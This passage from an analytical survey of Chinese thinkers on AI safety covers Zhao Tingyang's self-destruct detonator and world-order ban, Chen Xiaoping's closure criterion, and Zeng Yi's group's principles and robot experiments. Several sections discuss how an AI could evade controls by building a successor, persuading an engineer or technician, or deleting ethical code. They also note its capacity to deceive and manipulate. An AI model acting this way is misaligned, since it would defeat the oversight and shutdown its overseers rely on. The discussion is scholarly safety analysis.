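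He was more worried about the present, though. In a 2022 speech he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when robots approached human intelligence, but had lost it while machines were still rudimentary. He was referring to neural networks, whose behaviour their makers cannot explain or reliably predict. He proposed a "third generation" of AI that would combine the explicit knowledge of early expert systems with the data-driven learning that came after them.

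### Chen Xiaoping's closure criterion

Chen Xiaoping, a roboticist at the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei, approached safety through the setting in which a machine works. In papers from about 2019 and 2020, he proposed a closure criterion (*fengbixing zhunze*) for deciding where current methods are dependable. A setting is closed if its designers can bound in advance the situations that may arise. A system that reasons from a model needs a finite set of factors and rules that covers everything relevant, while a system that learns needs a finite set of examples that represents everything it will encounter. Go is closed because every legal position lies on the same board under the same rules. A stricter version of the criterion also requires that the system's mistakes not be fatal.

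In a hypothetical factory, a robot arm welds car doors behind a fence. There are three door models, a clamp that holds each door in one of four positions, and a gate that is either open or shut, which makes 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 situations. Engineers can test all of them and make the arm stop in the 12 where the gate is open, without teaching it what a human being is or why burning one is bad.

Engineers can never show that they have listed every situation a car might meet on an open street. A police officer may wave cars through a red light, a mattress may slide off a lorry, or a child may run out in a lion-dance costume. Engineers can add each case to the tests only after they have thought of it or it has happened. A million kilometres of driving without an accident provides evidence about how a car handles common situations, but very little about how it handles rare ones.

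Chen advised changing the setting when the method doesn't work in it. Designers can narrow the task, for instance by having the car drive only one mapped route in daylight. They can also rebuild the surroundings, with a fenced lane, a low speed limit and no pedestrians. Driverless metro trains have run this way for decades. Robotaxi operators do so only partly, since their cars share ordinary streets but stay within districts the company has chosen and mapped.

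The criterion turns Zhou's preference for weak AI into something engineers can apply, and it eases the conflict that Zhang described. The arm can have as much freedom as it needs inside the fence, because people control the fence. But the criterion suits chatbots poorly. A chatbot is useful largely because it accepts any question, so closing its setting would remove much of its value. The fence also protects people only if the machine can't open the gate or persuade a technician to open it. Chen framed the criterion for the methods of his day, and it remains good advice for those methods.

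### Where the positions went

In a 2021 survey with 1,032 valid responses, 77% of Chinese respondents said, like Huang, that strong AI should be developed (Zeng and Sun, 2023, *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*). Huang himself was becoming more cautious. That year he co-authored *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which set out technical defences against the risks of artificial general intelligence.

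In 2023 Huang signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, that asked laboratories to stop developing models larger than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. This was surprising given his 2018 reply, but it did not contradict it, because a six-month pause would not stop the evolution of intelligence. Signing the letter does imply a belief that people can influence the pace, an idea Huang had given little weight in 2018.

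His later statements, which Logogram follows up to mid-2025, are mixed. In 2024 he predicted that within 20 years AI would do anything people can do, orders of magnitude faster, and asked what would then be left for humans. He distinguished sudden dangers, like the first atomic bomb, from slow ones that are hard to measure, like pollution from chemical fertiliser and the flood of low-quality machine-written text. In 2025 he credited the letter with delaying GPT-5, which is implausible, since OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime.

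In the same interview, he said the right response to risk was to work faster on defences without slowing capabilities. He said that one should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp. The image plays on the Chinese word for contradiction, *maodun*, which is written "spear-shield" and comes from an old story about a merchant who claimed that his spear could pierce anything and his shield could stop anything. Huang has also called for as much investment in handling risks as in development, though he doubted that this would happen. It has not happened at BAAI, which he chairs. Logogram finds that the academy has produced little safety research.

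Zhou's position has gained new supporters, though most of them support a softer version. In February 2026 China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried excerpts from an interview with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences under the headline "Better slow than sorry". The occasion was an open letter, backed by some of the pioneers of AI, that asked for a temporary prohibition on developing superintelligence, whereas Zhou had set no time limit.

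## Zhao Tingyang, 2018 to 2021: a philosopher's conditions for surviving superintelligence

In 2018 Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at CASS, reached much the same conclusion as Zhou Zhihua, that nobody should build a conscious machine, but he did so through metaphysics and political theory. He was already well known in China for reviving *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), an old idea of a single world order that excludes no one. In a long essay that year, he distinguished several near-term worries about AI from a distant threat to human existence. He turned to machine self-consciousness in an article of January 2019, and in 2021 he published a fuller list of the conditions under which people might survive it.

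In *The Bostrom of China?*, Jeffrey Ding devoted an issue of a newsletter to the 2018 essay. The newsletter introduces English readers to Chinese writing on AI. Ding, then a graduate student at Oxford, had never heard of Zhao until a friend shared the essay.

### Cars, work and weapons

Ding summarizes the near-term worries as unemployment, estrangement between people, AI weapons, and a paradox of self-driving cars. Zhao reasonably separates the car paradox from the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. The bystander chooses once, in an emergency, and is in no danger. A carmaker has to choose years ahead for every car it sells, and the people the car might sacrifice include its own customers. If buyers refuse a car that would hit a wall to spare three pedestrians, the rule that saves the most lives in theory may never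 be used.

On unemployment, Zhao thought Marx had failed to foresee high technology. By 2021 he expected job losses to be temporary, as in earlier industrial revolutions, because new work would appear in services and in producing knowledge. He was more troubled by the loss of work as an experience. He thought people know the world partly through physical effort and dealing with one another, and he doubted that entertainment could replace either. If one technical system met every need, people would no longer need each other, and he thought much of the meaning of life depends on being needed. Zhao offered no evidence for this forecast. Many retired people live well without a job, but other people still need them, and Zhao expected that need to disappear.

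He also feared that a small class would use AI and gene editing to live longer and become smarter, then stop everyone else from doing the same. He argued that people tolerate differences of degree but might go to war over differences of kind, and that such a war could destroy humanity before any machine did.

### Self-consciousness over capability

Zhao's long-term worry was about "super AI", a machine that surpasses people in ability and is conscious of itself. This is narrower than the usual meaning of superintelligence, which doesn't require consciousness. *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?* (Zhao, 2019) traced the danger to a machine's self-consciousness "rather than its capacity". He reasoned that every useful machine outdoes people at something. AlphaGo threatens nobody by winning at Go, and a robot that could do many jobs would just be a new source of labour. He believed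 people could control any machine that had no self, however powerful it became.

Zhao's 2019 article describes self-consciousness in terms of two functions, which Qin Zizhong (2022) quotes in *人工智能的心智及其限度* ("The mind of AI and its limits"). A self-conscious mind can express anything, so everything can become an object of its thought. It can also think about its own thinking, and so examine the rules it thinks by and discover their limits.

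Zhao thought human language makes both possible, since people can use a language to write its dictionary and its grammar. A machine with an equally powerful language could describe its own program, judge it and write a different one. A Go program can't do this, because it ranks moves by their chance of winning and can't represent the question of whether winning is worthwhile.

Zhao doubted that ordinary computers would reach this point through improvement alone, and he drew on the work of the logician Kurt Gödel to support this view. In 1931 Gödel showed how to give every formula and proof in a formal system of arithmetic its own number, so that statements about proofs become statements about numbers, which the system can express. He used this method to build a sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in the system", which the system can't prove if it is consistent. Zhao concluded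 that a system does not reflect on itself until someone outside forces it to, so a computer would become self-conscious only if scientists built that ability into it.

The mathematics supports the opposite conclusion at least as well, because self-reference is common in formal systems and computer programs and has never produced a self. Gödel didn't have to add anything to arithmetic to make it describe its own proofs, since any system with enough arithmetic can already do this. Programs can also read and rewrite their own code, and programmers have used this ability since the first computers that stored programs in memory.

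Zhao also expected a computer asked for the last digit of pi to go on calculating forever, because it couldn't set a hopeless question aside as a person can. Today's chatbots answer at once that pi has no last digit. They also discuss their own sentences, explain grammar and write programs, including programs for training other AI systems. When Zhao discussed Alan Turing's conversation test, he suggested that command of language amounts to a capacity for self-consciousness. If so, these chatbots should already have that capacity, but few researchers would confidently say they do. A machine may therefore acquire command of language, and some ability to examine and change its own workings, without anyone knowing whether it has a self.

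Qin largely accepts Zhao's definition but objects that Zhao does not explain how a machine could become self-conscious or how to test whether it has. Qin proposes a test using an imaginary robot forest ranger, which scores each action by how far it advances a goal and how much it damages the robot. One two-step route gains 11 points and loses 1 for reduced efficiency, while another gains 13 and loses 3 for damaged hardware, so both score 10 overall. If the robot has learned on its own to prefer the first route, Qin counts this as functional evidence that it values itself.

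Qin presents the two-step version only as an illustration, and a longer version would compare the robot with ordinary people. But even the longer version would mainly detect self-preservation. A robot vacuum cleaner that avoids stairs would get partway to passing, even though it never examines the rules it runs on. Self-preservation may still be a more useful warning sign to measure than whether a machine examines its own rules.

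### Danger without a self

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne state the usual English-language worry without mentioning consciousness. The worry is that an AI with superhuman abilities could use them to pursue any goal, and some goals might involve destroying humanity, intentionally or accidentally.

Less capable machines can be dangerous without a self too. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system registered sunlight on clouds as American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. If the system had had the authority to launch, it could have started a nuclear war without being aware of it. Zhao's near-term list includes AI weapons, so his claim about self-consciousness is plausible only for the danger of a machine that rebels.

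Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher of technology at Fudan University in Shanghai, has moved away from the idea that AI will rebel. In a 2026 book, Yang argues that the greatest threat is a superintelligence's "autonomous logic" rather than malevolence, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). Yang also argues that even an aligned system could cause a "civilizational reset" by pursuing human goals without limit.

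Zhao's argument is stronger if "self-consciousness" means only the ability to examine and rewrite one's own rules, with no inner experience. A machine that can do this is harder to control than one that can't. But that ability is a capability, so Zhao's contrast between self-consciousness and capability disappears. The philosopher Jiang Yi thought the whole debate suffered from this kind of confusion. Jiang (2019), published in the same journal that October, asked scientists and philosophers to distinguish intelligence from consciousness before arguing about whether AI could have a self.

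Wang and Ma's *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society* argues that AI could in principle be conscious, and uses evolutionary theory and game theory to show how it might live in harmony with people. This argument establishes at most that coexistence is possible, whereas Zhao wanted to know whether anyone should rely on it.

### A mind without desires

Zhao advised against value loading. He considered human beings the most dangerous creatures on Earth, because their desires drive them into conflict and their values justify it. Zhu Song-Chun had wanted robots to learn human preferences from people's choices, but Zhao thought that teaching machines human desires and values would copy the source of all hostility. People's values also conflict, so a machine that adopted one group's values might despise everyone else. He thought a self-conscious machine would probably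 delete any ethical code that served people at its own expense, as if it were a virus. He hoped that a super AI, if one ever appeared, would have no preferences, and compared such a mind to the Buddha nature.

These last two ideas conflict. A machine with no preferences would have no reason to do anything, including delete its code. It could not choose between treating a patient and leaving the patient alone. A machine that acts has to rank some outcomes above others, so a great deal depends on which ranking its makers gave it. The prediction about deletion also assumes that the machine has interests of its own before it has any values. If care for people were among its basic goals, the machine would have a reason to protect that care. Nobody yet knows how to install such goals reliably, so Zhao was right to doubt the method, but his argument doesn't show that it must fail.

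Zhao illustrated the danger with the Monkey King from the novel *Journey to the West*. The gods imprison this immortal under a mountain and still fear him, and he stops being a threat only when he becomes a Buddha. Zhao concluded that people should not create a Monkey King of their own. But in the novel, after the Monkey King is released, a monk controls him with a headband that tightens when the monk recites a spell, and the band disappears once the Monkey King becomes a Buddha. Many alignment researchers hope to follow the same order by controlling AI first and trusting it later.

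### Energy for both

Zhao's first condition for coexistence is a nearly limitless energy supply, from very efficient solar power or nuclear fusion, so that people and machines need not compete for energy. They could still compete for land, metals and computer chips, and a machine that expected people to switch it off would have another motive for conflict.

Zhao's own account of scarcity also counts against the condition. He argued that some goods, such as power and status, are valuable only because few people have them, so abundance can never end the struggle for them. Control over the Earth's future is a good of this kind, because people and machines can't both have the final decision, even if fusion reactors supply enough energy for both.

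### The self-destruct mechanism

The second condition is a detonator inside the machine's software. If the system tries to alter or delete its program or the detonator, it triggers an irreversible command to destroy itself. Zhao named the device after Gödel, who had found that formal systems have gaps they cannot close from within. Zhao imagined a similar weak point that even a self-reflecting machine could not remove. He called it a philosopher's fancy that would need science to make it real.

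Gödel's theorem does not supply such a weak point, because it concerns what a system can prove, and a machine can disable a device without proving anything about arithmetic. A related result from computer science, that no general method can determine what every possible program will do, makes the detonator harder to build. A guard can block every change to one particular file, but it can't always tell whether the machine has written a new program to replace itself.

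A system that understood the trigger could therefore escape the detonator without altering its own program, by building a successor without one or persuading an engineer to remove it. Neural networks raise a further difficulty, because most of their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers rather than on written code. If changing those numbers counts as altering the program, ordinary learning sets off the detonator, but if it doesn't, the system can change almost completely without setting it off. A chatbot's behaviour can even change within a conversation while its numbers stay the same.

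Zhao conceded that a self-reflecting machine might crack any program people designed. He also conceded that a malfunctioning machine might insist on destroying itself after people had come to depend on it for survival, and the detonator would give it an easy way to do so. An attacker could exploit the same weakness. If hospitals and power stations relied on the machine, a fake attempt to rewrite its program might be enough to shut them down.

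By 2021 Zhao had concluded that the only completely safe course was to forbid all-powerful AI capable of self-reflection. He based the ban on *shengsheng*, a phrase from the ancient *Book of Changes* that roughly means life continuing to flourish. On his reading, people make things to secure their future, so they must not develop a technology that could destroy the species or civilisation. The rule applies however unlikely that destruction is. Read strictly, it would forbid rockets that can push an asteroid away from the Earth, because they could also push one towards it, even if they made human survival more likely.

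Yang reports that the detonator's proposer has since abandoned the idea. In *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, Yang (2025) suggests that a superintelligence should instead treat human beings as ends in themselves. It would shut itself down when people ordered it to, without copying itself elsewhere or talking them out of the order. Yang compares this to human self-sacrifice in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* ("Rethinking the continuity theory of AI"), also from 2025. Such a machine would be safer than one with a built-in detonator, but Yang's proposal assumes that its makers have already solved value loading, which Zhao thought unreliable.

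### A world order to enforce the ban

A ban needs someone to enforce it. Zhao thought ethics was too weak to restrain capital, technology and political power once they acted together. He also thought that no existing political system, including democracy, reliably turned individually rational choices into a collectively rational one. He therefore proposed a *tianxia* system, with a world constitution and institutions able to enforce it.

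The system has three principles. First, the whole world becomes one political unit, so that no state can push its burdens onto outsiders. Second, reducing harm to one another takes priority over maximising each party's gain, a rule Zhao calls relational rationality. Third, an improvement for one party must bring an improvement for all, which he calls Confucian improvement. Economists use a weaker standard, the Pareto improvement, in which someone gains and nobody loses. If two countries start with 5 points each, a change to 9 and 5 is a Pareto improvement but fails Zhao's test, while a change to 9 and 6 meets both standards.

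An invented example shows the problem he wanted to solve. Two states each decide whether to build super AI, and the first number in each cell is state A's payoff:

| | B abstains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A abstains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A builds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each state does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and each gets a payoff of 1 instead of 3. Under relational rationality, both would abstain.

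But the 5 in the table depends on super AI serving the state that builds it. Zhao, like Zhou Zhihua, denied that it would. He believed that even a benevolent super AI would rule humanity, so no state would really get the 5. States would still compete to build very capable machines that are not self-conscious, which Zhao considered useful and controllable. They might build a self-conscious one by accident, just as they might accidentally break Zhou's rule against strong AI, and a world authority would have the same difficulty deciding which experiments to prohibit.

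Zhao set out principles for this order without saying who would build it in time. The history of nuclear weapons is discouraging. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, the Soviet Union rejected the plan, and by the time the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, at least five countries had nuclear weapons. Governments moved faster on the ozone layer, agreeing in 1987 to cut the chemicals responsible for the damage, two years after scientists reported a hole over Antarctica. They did this without a world constitution, but industry could develop substitutes for those chemicals, and a substitute for super AI is harder to imagine.

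The privileged class Zhao feared would also want to control any authority strong enough to stop every laboratory. The legitimacy of such an authority was already disputed before he published the 2021 list. *Berlin debates*, by Zhao, Feger and colleagues, records a discussion of the German edition of his book on *tianxia* at the Free University of Berlin in November 2019. The subjects included equality and democracy, human rights, and the gap between how the world is and how it ought to be. Reaching agreement on those questions would probably take longer than negotiating a treaty limited to a few kinds of AI.

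### After ChatGPT

Zhao collected his essays on AI in a 2022 book. *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, a review by Zhou Xuejian, explains that the book's title pairs the "myth" of a new, superior being with an "elegy" for humanity. Zhou finds a fresh perspective in the book and treats it as evidence that Chinese philosophy has something to contribute on AI. Zhou also highlights the claim that if an AI invented a universal language equal to human speech, it could reinterpret and rebuild every other program in that language.

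Yang objects to a different part of the theory, Zhao's use of "upgrade of existence" for an invention that opens up new ways of living and defines a new possible world. Yang thinks "upgrade" suggests too much continuity for superintelligence and prefers "leap", borrowed from the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard. Yang adds that people facing a superintelligence may have no choice but to trust it unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God. In the biblical story, that trust brings Abraham to the point of killing his son. It is hard to see why people who still had a choice would put themselves in that position, and Zhao's ban was meant to preserve that choice.

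The English edition of Zhao's book, *The Future of Bi-Subjectivities When AI Speaks Its Mind* (Zhao 2027), divides the essays into those from before ChatGPT and those from the "ChatGPT era". The first part includes the essays on near-term worries and self-consciousness. The second part has three essays, on the questions about knowledge that AI raises again for humanity, on consciousness reflecting on itself, and on a "new enlightenment" based on thinking in verbs. These newer essays are mainly about knowledge and consciousness rather than further safety conditions.

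Zhao has become less confident that any safety condition will work. In his 2026 recommendation of Yang's book, he wrote that every strategy for dealing with superintelligence had shortcomings and might fail. He called for better solutions and hoped that "time will be willing to wait for humanity".

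## Zeng Yi's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences: Harmonious AI and robot experiments

Zeng Yi, who runs a laboratory for brain-inspired AI at the CAS Institute of Automation, thinks a machine without a self can never be moral. This is nearly the opposite of the view of Zhao Tingyang, who wanted to forbid machines that have a self. From 2018 his group published principles for how people and AI should treat each other, compared them with principles from other countries, and built robots that could tell themselves apart from other robots. Zeng saw the robots as a first step towards machines that would understand and care about people, and so live in harmony with them.

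### The Harmonious AI Principles

The Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, which Zeng's group put online in 2018, gave duties to people as well as to AI, whereas most ethical codes of the time only restricted what developers' systems could do to people. According to the summary in Heath's *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics* (2020), which draws on Danit Gal's study of East Asian attitudes, the principles aim at harmony through mutual respect, empathy and altruism. People should allow an AI its privacy and should not be biased against machines, and AI owes people the same consideration.

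These duties fit the AI of 2018 badly. A face recognition program had no privacy to respect, and someone may have distrusted it because they knew its error rate. The duties make sense only for a future machine with interests of its own, and few people in authority were thinking about such a machine. Heath reports that on Gal's scale from "tool" to "partner", the Chinese government and Chinese companies were towards the tool end, while academics and popular culture showed a strong interest in AI as a partner.

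Zeng objected to "human-centred" AI, the usual phrase in other countries' codes. He expected society to include machines that were living, thinking beings, so a code that considered only human interests would become outdated. He also thought a human-centred approach left out the rest of nature. In June 2019, a month after the release of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), whose drafting he led, Zeng spoke to the state broadcaster CGTN about China's new national principles. *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu, 2019) quotes him as saying that many companies took a human-centric approach, but that China wanted to promote "the harmony between the human and ecology".

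The second objection is weaker than it looks, because people care about forests and whales, and AI that serves human values can protect both. The two approaches lead to different decisions only when interests conflict. Suppose a hospital needs the electricity that keeps a conscious machine running. A human-centred code requires switching the machine off, whereas a harmonious one requires weighing the machine's interest in staying on. The 2018 principles, at least in Heath's summary, don't specify how much weight that interest should get.

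### Linking 27 sets of principles

The group also surveyed AI principles proposed by others. In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) collected 27 proposals: 13 from universities, professional societies and non-profits, ten from industry, and four that they classed as governmental. They chose keywords for ten topics: humanity, collaboration, sharing, fairness, transparency, privacy, security, safety, accountability, and AGI or superintelligence. They measured each proposal's coverage as the share of these topics it mentioned at least once.

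Different organisations use different words for the same thing, so the group widened each keyword with word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program computes from the contexts in which a word appears. The similarity of two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

In a toy example with two numbers per word, let "fairness" be (3, 4), "unfair" (4, 3) and "banana" (4, −3). "Fairness" and "unfair" score 24/25, or 0.96, while "fairness" and "banana" score 0. The group ranked candidate words by similarity to each keyword, using vectors that Google had trained on news text, and kept every word above the first one that clearly meant something else. The list for "fairness" included "unfair", since opposites tend to appear in similar sentences. This was useful because a document that condemns unfair treatment is discussing fairness.

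One proposal covered all ten topics. The group's own Harmonious AI Principles covered eight, which tied them for seventh place, but they ranked 16th when the group counted individual keywords, because they went into little detail. Most proposals did not discuss AGI or superintelligence. Companies wrote more about collaboration and less about privacy and security, while the governmental texts mentioned accountability significantly less often than the academic ones. But there were only four governmental texts, two from the same Japanese ministry and the others from the British House of Lords and a European advisory group, which is too few to support a claim about governments.

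The Harmonious AI Principles were also the only Chinese document among the 27, so the study can't show how Chinese principles differ from Western ones. The researchers who made the comparison had written the Chinese document themselves.

A more general limit of keyword counts is that they record whether a document mentions a subject, not what it commits anyone to do. A company that wrote "we have no plans to address superintelligence" would count as covering the topic. Zeng and colleagues recognised that words could mislead. "Race" meant an arms race in one code and ethnicity in another. "Self-improvement" was a danger in an AI system but a duty for members of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence.

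The study ended by recommending more attention to safety, long-term planning for AGI and superintelligence, and a move from human-centred to "harmonious" design. The keyword count supports the call for long-term planning but gives little support to the call for harmony, because harmony was not among the hand-picked keywords. The group based that call on its reading of the texts, some of which were not purely human-centred. The Montreal Declaration covered the well-being of all sentient creatures, and under the Japanese society's guidelines an AI could become "a member or a quasi-member of society" if it obeyed the same rules as people.

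By the end of October 2020 the group had found at least 76 proposals. In the 2020 slides *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, Zeng reported that none covered more than 70% of a longer list of more specific topics. (The proposal with full marks in 2018 had only ten broad topics to cover.) Zeng concluded that principles should "complete each other" rather than compete. This works when one document leaves out what another includes, but not when they disagree. For example, the engineers' association IEEE had recommended that AI systems always remain subordinate to human judgement and control, at least for the foreseeable future, which no framework can combine with a partnership of equals.

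### Optimizing symbiosis

Zeng calls his goal "optimizing symbiosis", a state in which humans, AI and nature live together and benefit one another. The slides trace the idea to Confucian harmony and summarize it as "Be in Harmony, yet be different!" They also cite the Japanese concept of *wa*, which they describe as peaceful unity and conformity within a group. The two ideals are in tension, because a group that values conformity has little room for a member as different as an intelligent machine.

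Zeng argued that AI could become a tool, a partner or an enemy, depending partly on how people build it today, according to Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All*. In a later interview on the Chinese Academy of Sciences website, he said he expected AI to remain a tool for now, though society might one day count it as a quasi-member.

Optimizing anything, however, requires a measure of better and worse. If a data centre drew cooling water from a river, the AI would gain computing power, the farmers downstream would lose part of a harvest, and some of the fish would die. Symbiosis rules out solutions in which one party takes everything, but many others remain, and Zeng's theory gives no way to weigh the harvest, the fish and the computing power against each other. Zhao Tingyang's rule that every party must gain would at least settle this case by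 blocking the data centre until it compensated the others.

Zeng's slides also use the real case of China's food delivery riders. When some riders delivered faster, the planning software required the others to match their speed, and riders who were late lost money. Riders broke traffic rules to save time and risked being killed. Zeng commented that AI systems "do not know what it means to kill people." He believed that they process information without understanding it, and that understanding requires thought, which requires a self.

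The case supports a simpler diagnosis at least as well. The managers of the delivery companies knew what death means, and they could have set longer deadlines. A 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, quoted in the same slides, fits better. He said that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

### Three robots and a mirror

The laboratory's best-known experiment on machine self-awareness used three humanoid robots that looked exactly alike. In *Toward Robot Self-Consciousness (II)*, Zeng, Zhao, Bai and colleagues (2018) had the robots wave their arms at random in front of a mirror, all at the same time. Each robot had to work out which reflection was its own.

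The robots couldn't tell themselves apart by appearance, so they used movement. During training, each robot learned how the angle of its arm corresponded to the angle it saw. The learning rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, strengthens the connection between two simulated neurons when one fires shortly before the other. In an example from the study, one robot kept returning its arm to 88° while the other two each made 100 random movements. After training, the strongest connection from the first robot's "88° arm" neuron led to its "88° seen" neuron, because only the other robots' angles varied.

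In the test, the robot predicted what it should see and looked for the reflection that matched. The camera's measurements typically varied by 3.69°, so the group counted a difference of up to 4° as a match. The following angles are invented to show how this works:

| | First moment | Second moment | Third moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's own arm | 88° | 30° | 140° |
| Left reflection | 12° | 95° | 61° |
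| Middle reflection | 90° | 29° | 137° |
| Right reflection | 87° | 170° | 52° |

The right-hand reflection matches once by chance, but only the middle one matches every time. If the angles were spread evenly around a full circle, another robot's arm would match at a given moment about once in 45 tries, and three times in a row about once in 90,000. The real test used 20 points in each cycle of movement. All three robots identified themselves in all nine tests.

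This is sound engineering, since a robot that can't pick out its own arm among others will struggle to control it, but it is much weaker as evidence of self-consciousness. The robots solved a matching problem with equipment their makers had supplied, including an image detector trained on 4,000 pictures of arms and heads. If all three robots had moved identically, they could not have identified themselves by movement alone. In *Robot passes the mirror test by inner speech*, Pipitone and Chella (2021) describe this kind of matching as the existing approach to the mirror test in robotics. They wanted a robot to reason about its reflection in words instead.

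The test for animals is different. Researchers secretly put a dot of odourless dye on the animal's face, where it can see the dot only in a mirror, and watch whether it touches the spot. Nobody tells the animal what to look for or why it should care. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2017) noted a continuing dispute over whether an animal that fails lacks self-recognition or the test is inadequate. Gong Neng's team at another of the academy's institutes had found that monkeys recognised themselves spontaneously after learning to link what they saw with where they felt their bodies to be. Cleaner wrasse, which are small reef fish, also seem to react to a mark. According to the Davidson Institute, they saw a brown dot on their necks in the mirror and then rubbed the spot on the aquarium floor. Biologists still disagree about what the fish's success shows, and a robot's success with a purpose-built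 matching system is even weaker evidence of self-knowledge.

### The blindfold and the ladybird

The group next wanted a robot to understand that somebody else could be wrong. Psychologists test this ability in children with a story about Sally, who puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. When asked where Sally will look for the marble, most four-year-olds say the basket, but most three-year-olds say the box, where the marble is. Passing the test requires a theory of mind, the ability to attribute to others beliefs that differ from one's own.

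In *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2020) adapted an infant theory-of-mind test for robots. In the infant test, children first learn from their own experience whether a blindfold blocks the view. Some robots practised with an opaque blindfold and others with an identical-looking one they could see through. No robot saw another wearing a blindfold during training. The robots also learned that an object inside a box continues to exist.

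In the test, a red robot watched a toy ladybird go into a yellow box on the left. The experimenters then held a blindfold in front of a blue robot, moved the ladybird to a green box on the right, and took the blindfold away. They asked the red robot where the ladybird was "according to the blue robot". Robots that had practised with the opaque blindfold pointed to the yellow box, but pointed to the green box when asked where they themselves thought the ladybird was. For robots that knew the blindfold was transparent, the correct answer to both questions was the green box, since the blue robot would have watched the move. In a second test, the blue robot turned its back instead of wearing a blindfold.

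The result is elegant because the same scene leads to different answers depending on what the robot has experienced. But the robots had little left to learn. The two networks that learned had only 37 simulated neurons between them, and the engineers had fixed all the other connections. These included separate routes for the robot's own belief and the other robot's belief, and the wording of the question determined which one the robot reported. Zeng and colleagues also tested an "immature" version with fewer neurons or with the inhibitory connections cut, and concluded that the missing parts were essential to theory of mind. The test shows that their model needs those parts, but finding out whether a child's brain needs them would take experiments on children.

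*On computational models of theory of mind and the imitative reinforcement learning* points out that false-belief tasks are the usual way to judge such systems. These tasks are narrow, because a robot can pass them by tracking where another robot last saw a ladybird, without knowing that the other robot might want the ladybird, be frightened of it or be embarrassed by its mistake.

### From a self to morality

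Zeng's laboratory treated the two experiments as parts of one project. The 2020 paper described distinguishing oneself from others as a premise of theory of mind and used the mirror robots' self-model to make that distinction. *BrainCog* (2022), a description of the group's software platform, combined body perception and theory of mind in a single model of social cognition. The same year, *A Brain-Inspired Theory of Mind Spiking Neural Network for Reducing Safety Risks* proposed that an AI should infer others' false beliefs to keep them out of danger. For example, a delivery robot might realise that a cyclist can't see the van behind a hedge and warn her.

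*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sets out the full argument. It holds that a machine needs a self before it can think, and that a self lets it understand other minds by comparison with its own. Understanding others makes empathy possible, and empathy leads to moral behaviour. The paper bases this sequence on mammalian evolution, in which care for offspring gradually extended to mates, relatives and larger groups. It also draws on Wang Yangming, a Confucian philosopher of the Ming dynasty. On this reading, an untrained AI is neither good nor evil, training on human data puts both into it, and human feedback is supposed to teach it to tell them apart. The group thinks that feedback fails because the AI doesn't understand what it has learned. *Brain-inspired and Self-based Artificial Intelligence* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues,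 2024) had also argued that current AI cannot think because it lacks a sense of self.

The group's own papers contain evidence that a machine can model other minds without a self. The 2020 paper describes ToMnet, a program that learned to predict the behaviour of agents in a simple grid world just by watching them. It passed a Sally-Anne test without needing to be able to do what the agents did. The 2025 paper cites research in which language models understood and induced false beliefs in others. If those models have no self, as the group maintains, then a machine doesn't need one to understand and deceive another mind.

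Using oneself as a model for others can also lead to mistakes. A robot that has only experienced the transparent blindfold can't tell it apart from the opaque kind, so it will conclude that a robot wearing the opaque one can see. People make the same mistake when they assume that everyone enjoys surprise parties because they do. A superintelligence that never tired or felt pain would have even less in common with the people it was trying to understand.

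Understanding doesn't produce sympathy, either. Once the red robot knows that the blue one will look in the wrong box, it can point to the right one or keep the ladybird for itself. Zhu Song-Chun gives a similar example of a strategist who modelled a rival general in order to outwit him. Zeng and colleagues themselves warn that an AI could use its theory of mind for deception, concealment and manipulation, so they want "principled constraints" and real-time human oversight as well as empathy. That combination is sensible, but it means that the path from self to morality can't be relied on alone.

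A machine that truly shared people's feelings might still act badly. Parents feel more for their own child than for a thousand strangers, and the loyalty that holds a group together can make it cruel to outsiders. Someone who can't bear a child's crying may put off a vaccination the child needs. Mammals also evolved to care for their young because animals that neglected them left fewer descendants. Machines lack that evolutionary pressure, so designers would have to make them care by some other means, and the mirror and blindfold experiments did not attempt this.

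The argument still has some value, because a machine that understood why hurting people is bad could handle cases for which nobody had written a rule. Zhao feared that a self-aware machine would delete any code that served people at its own expense, while Zeng hopes it would keep that code because it cared about people. The robot experiments don't show which prediction is more likely.

### Duties between humans and living AI

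In 2023 the group worked out the mutual duties of 2018 in much more detail. Zeng, Lu and Sun (2023), in *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*, imagined a society with at least nine forms of life, among them artificial animals and plants, people enhanced by brain implants, and "digital humans" copied into computers. They treated today's AI as lifeless "machine intelligence" but defined AGI and superintelligence as alive. Eleven principles apply to AGI and superintelligence, six to humans and five to everyone. Many come in pairs:

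| Subject | What AGI and superintelligence should do | What humans should do |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Use or share private information only with explicit informed consent | Respect AI's privacy unless it actually threatens human safety |
| Bias | Avoid bias when interpreting people | Avoid prejudice against other higher intelligences |
| Empathy | Match or surpass humans in empathy and altruism | Not do to other life what they would not want it to do to them |
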